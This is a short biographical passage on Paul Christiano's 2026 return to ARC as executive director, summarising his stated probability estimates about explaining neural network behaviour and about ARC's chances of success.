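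Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he writes that every computational behaviour very likely has a good explanation, but he gives less than a 50% chance that finding one is about as easy as training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.
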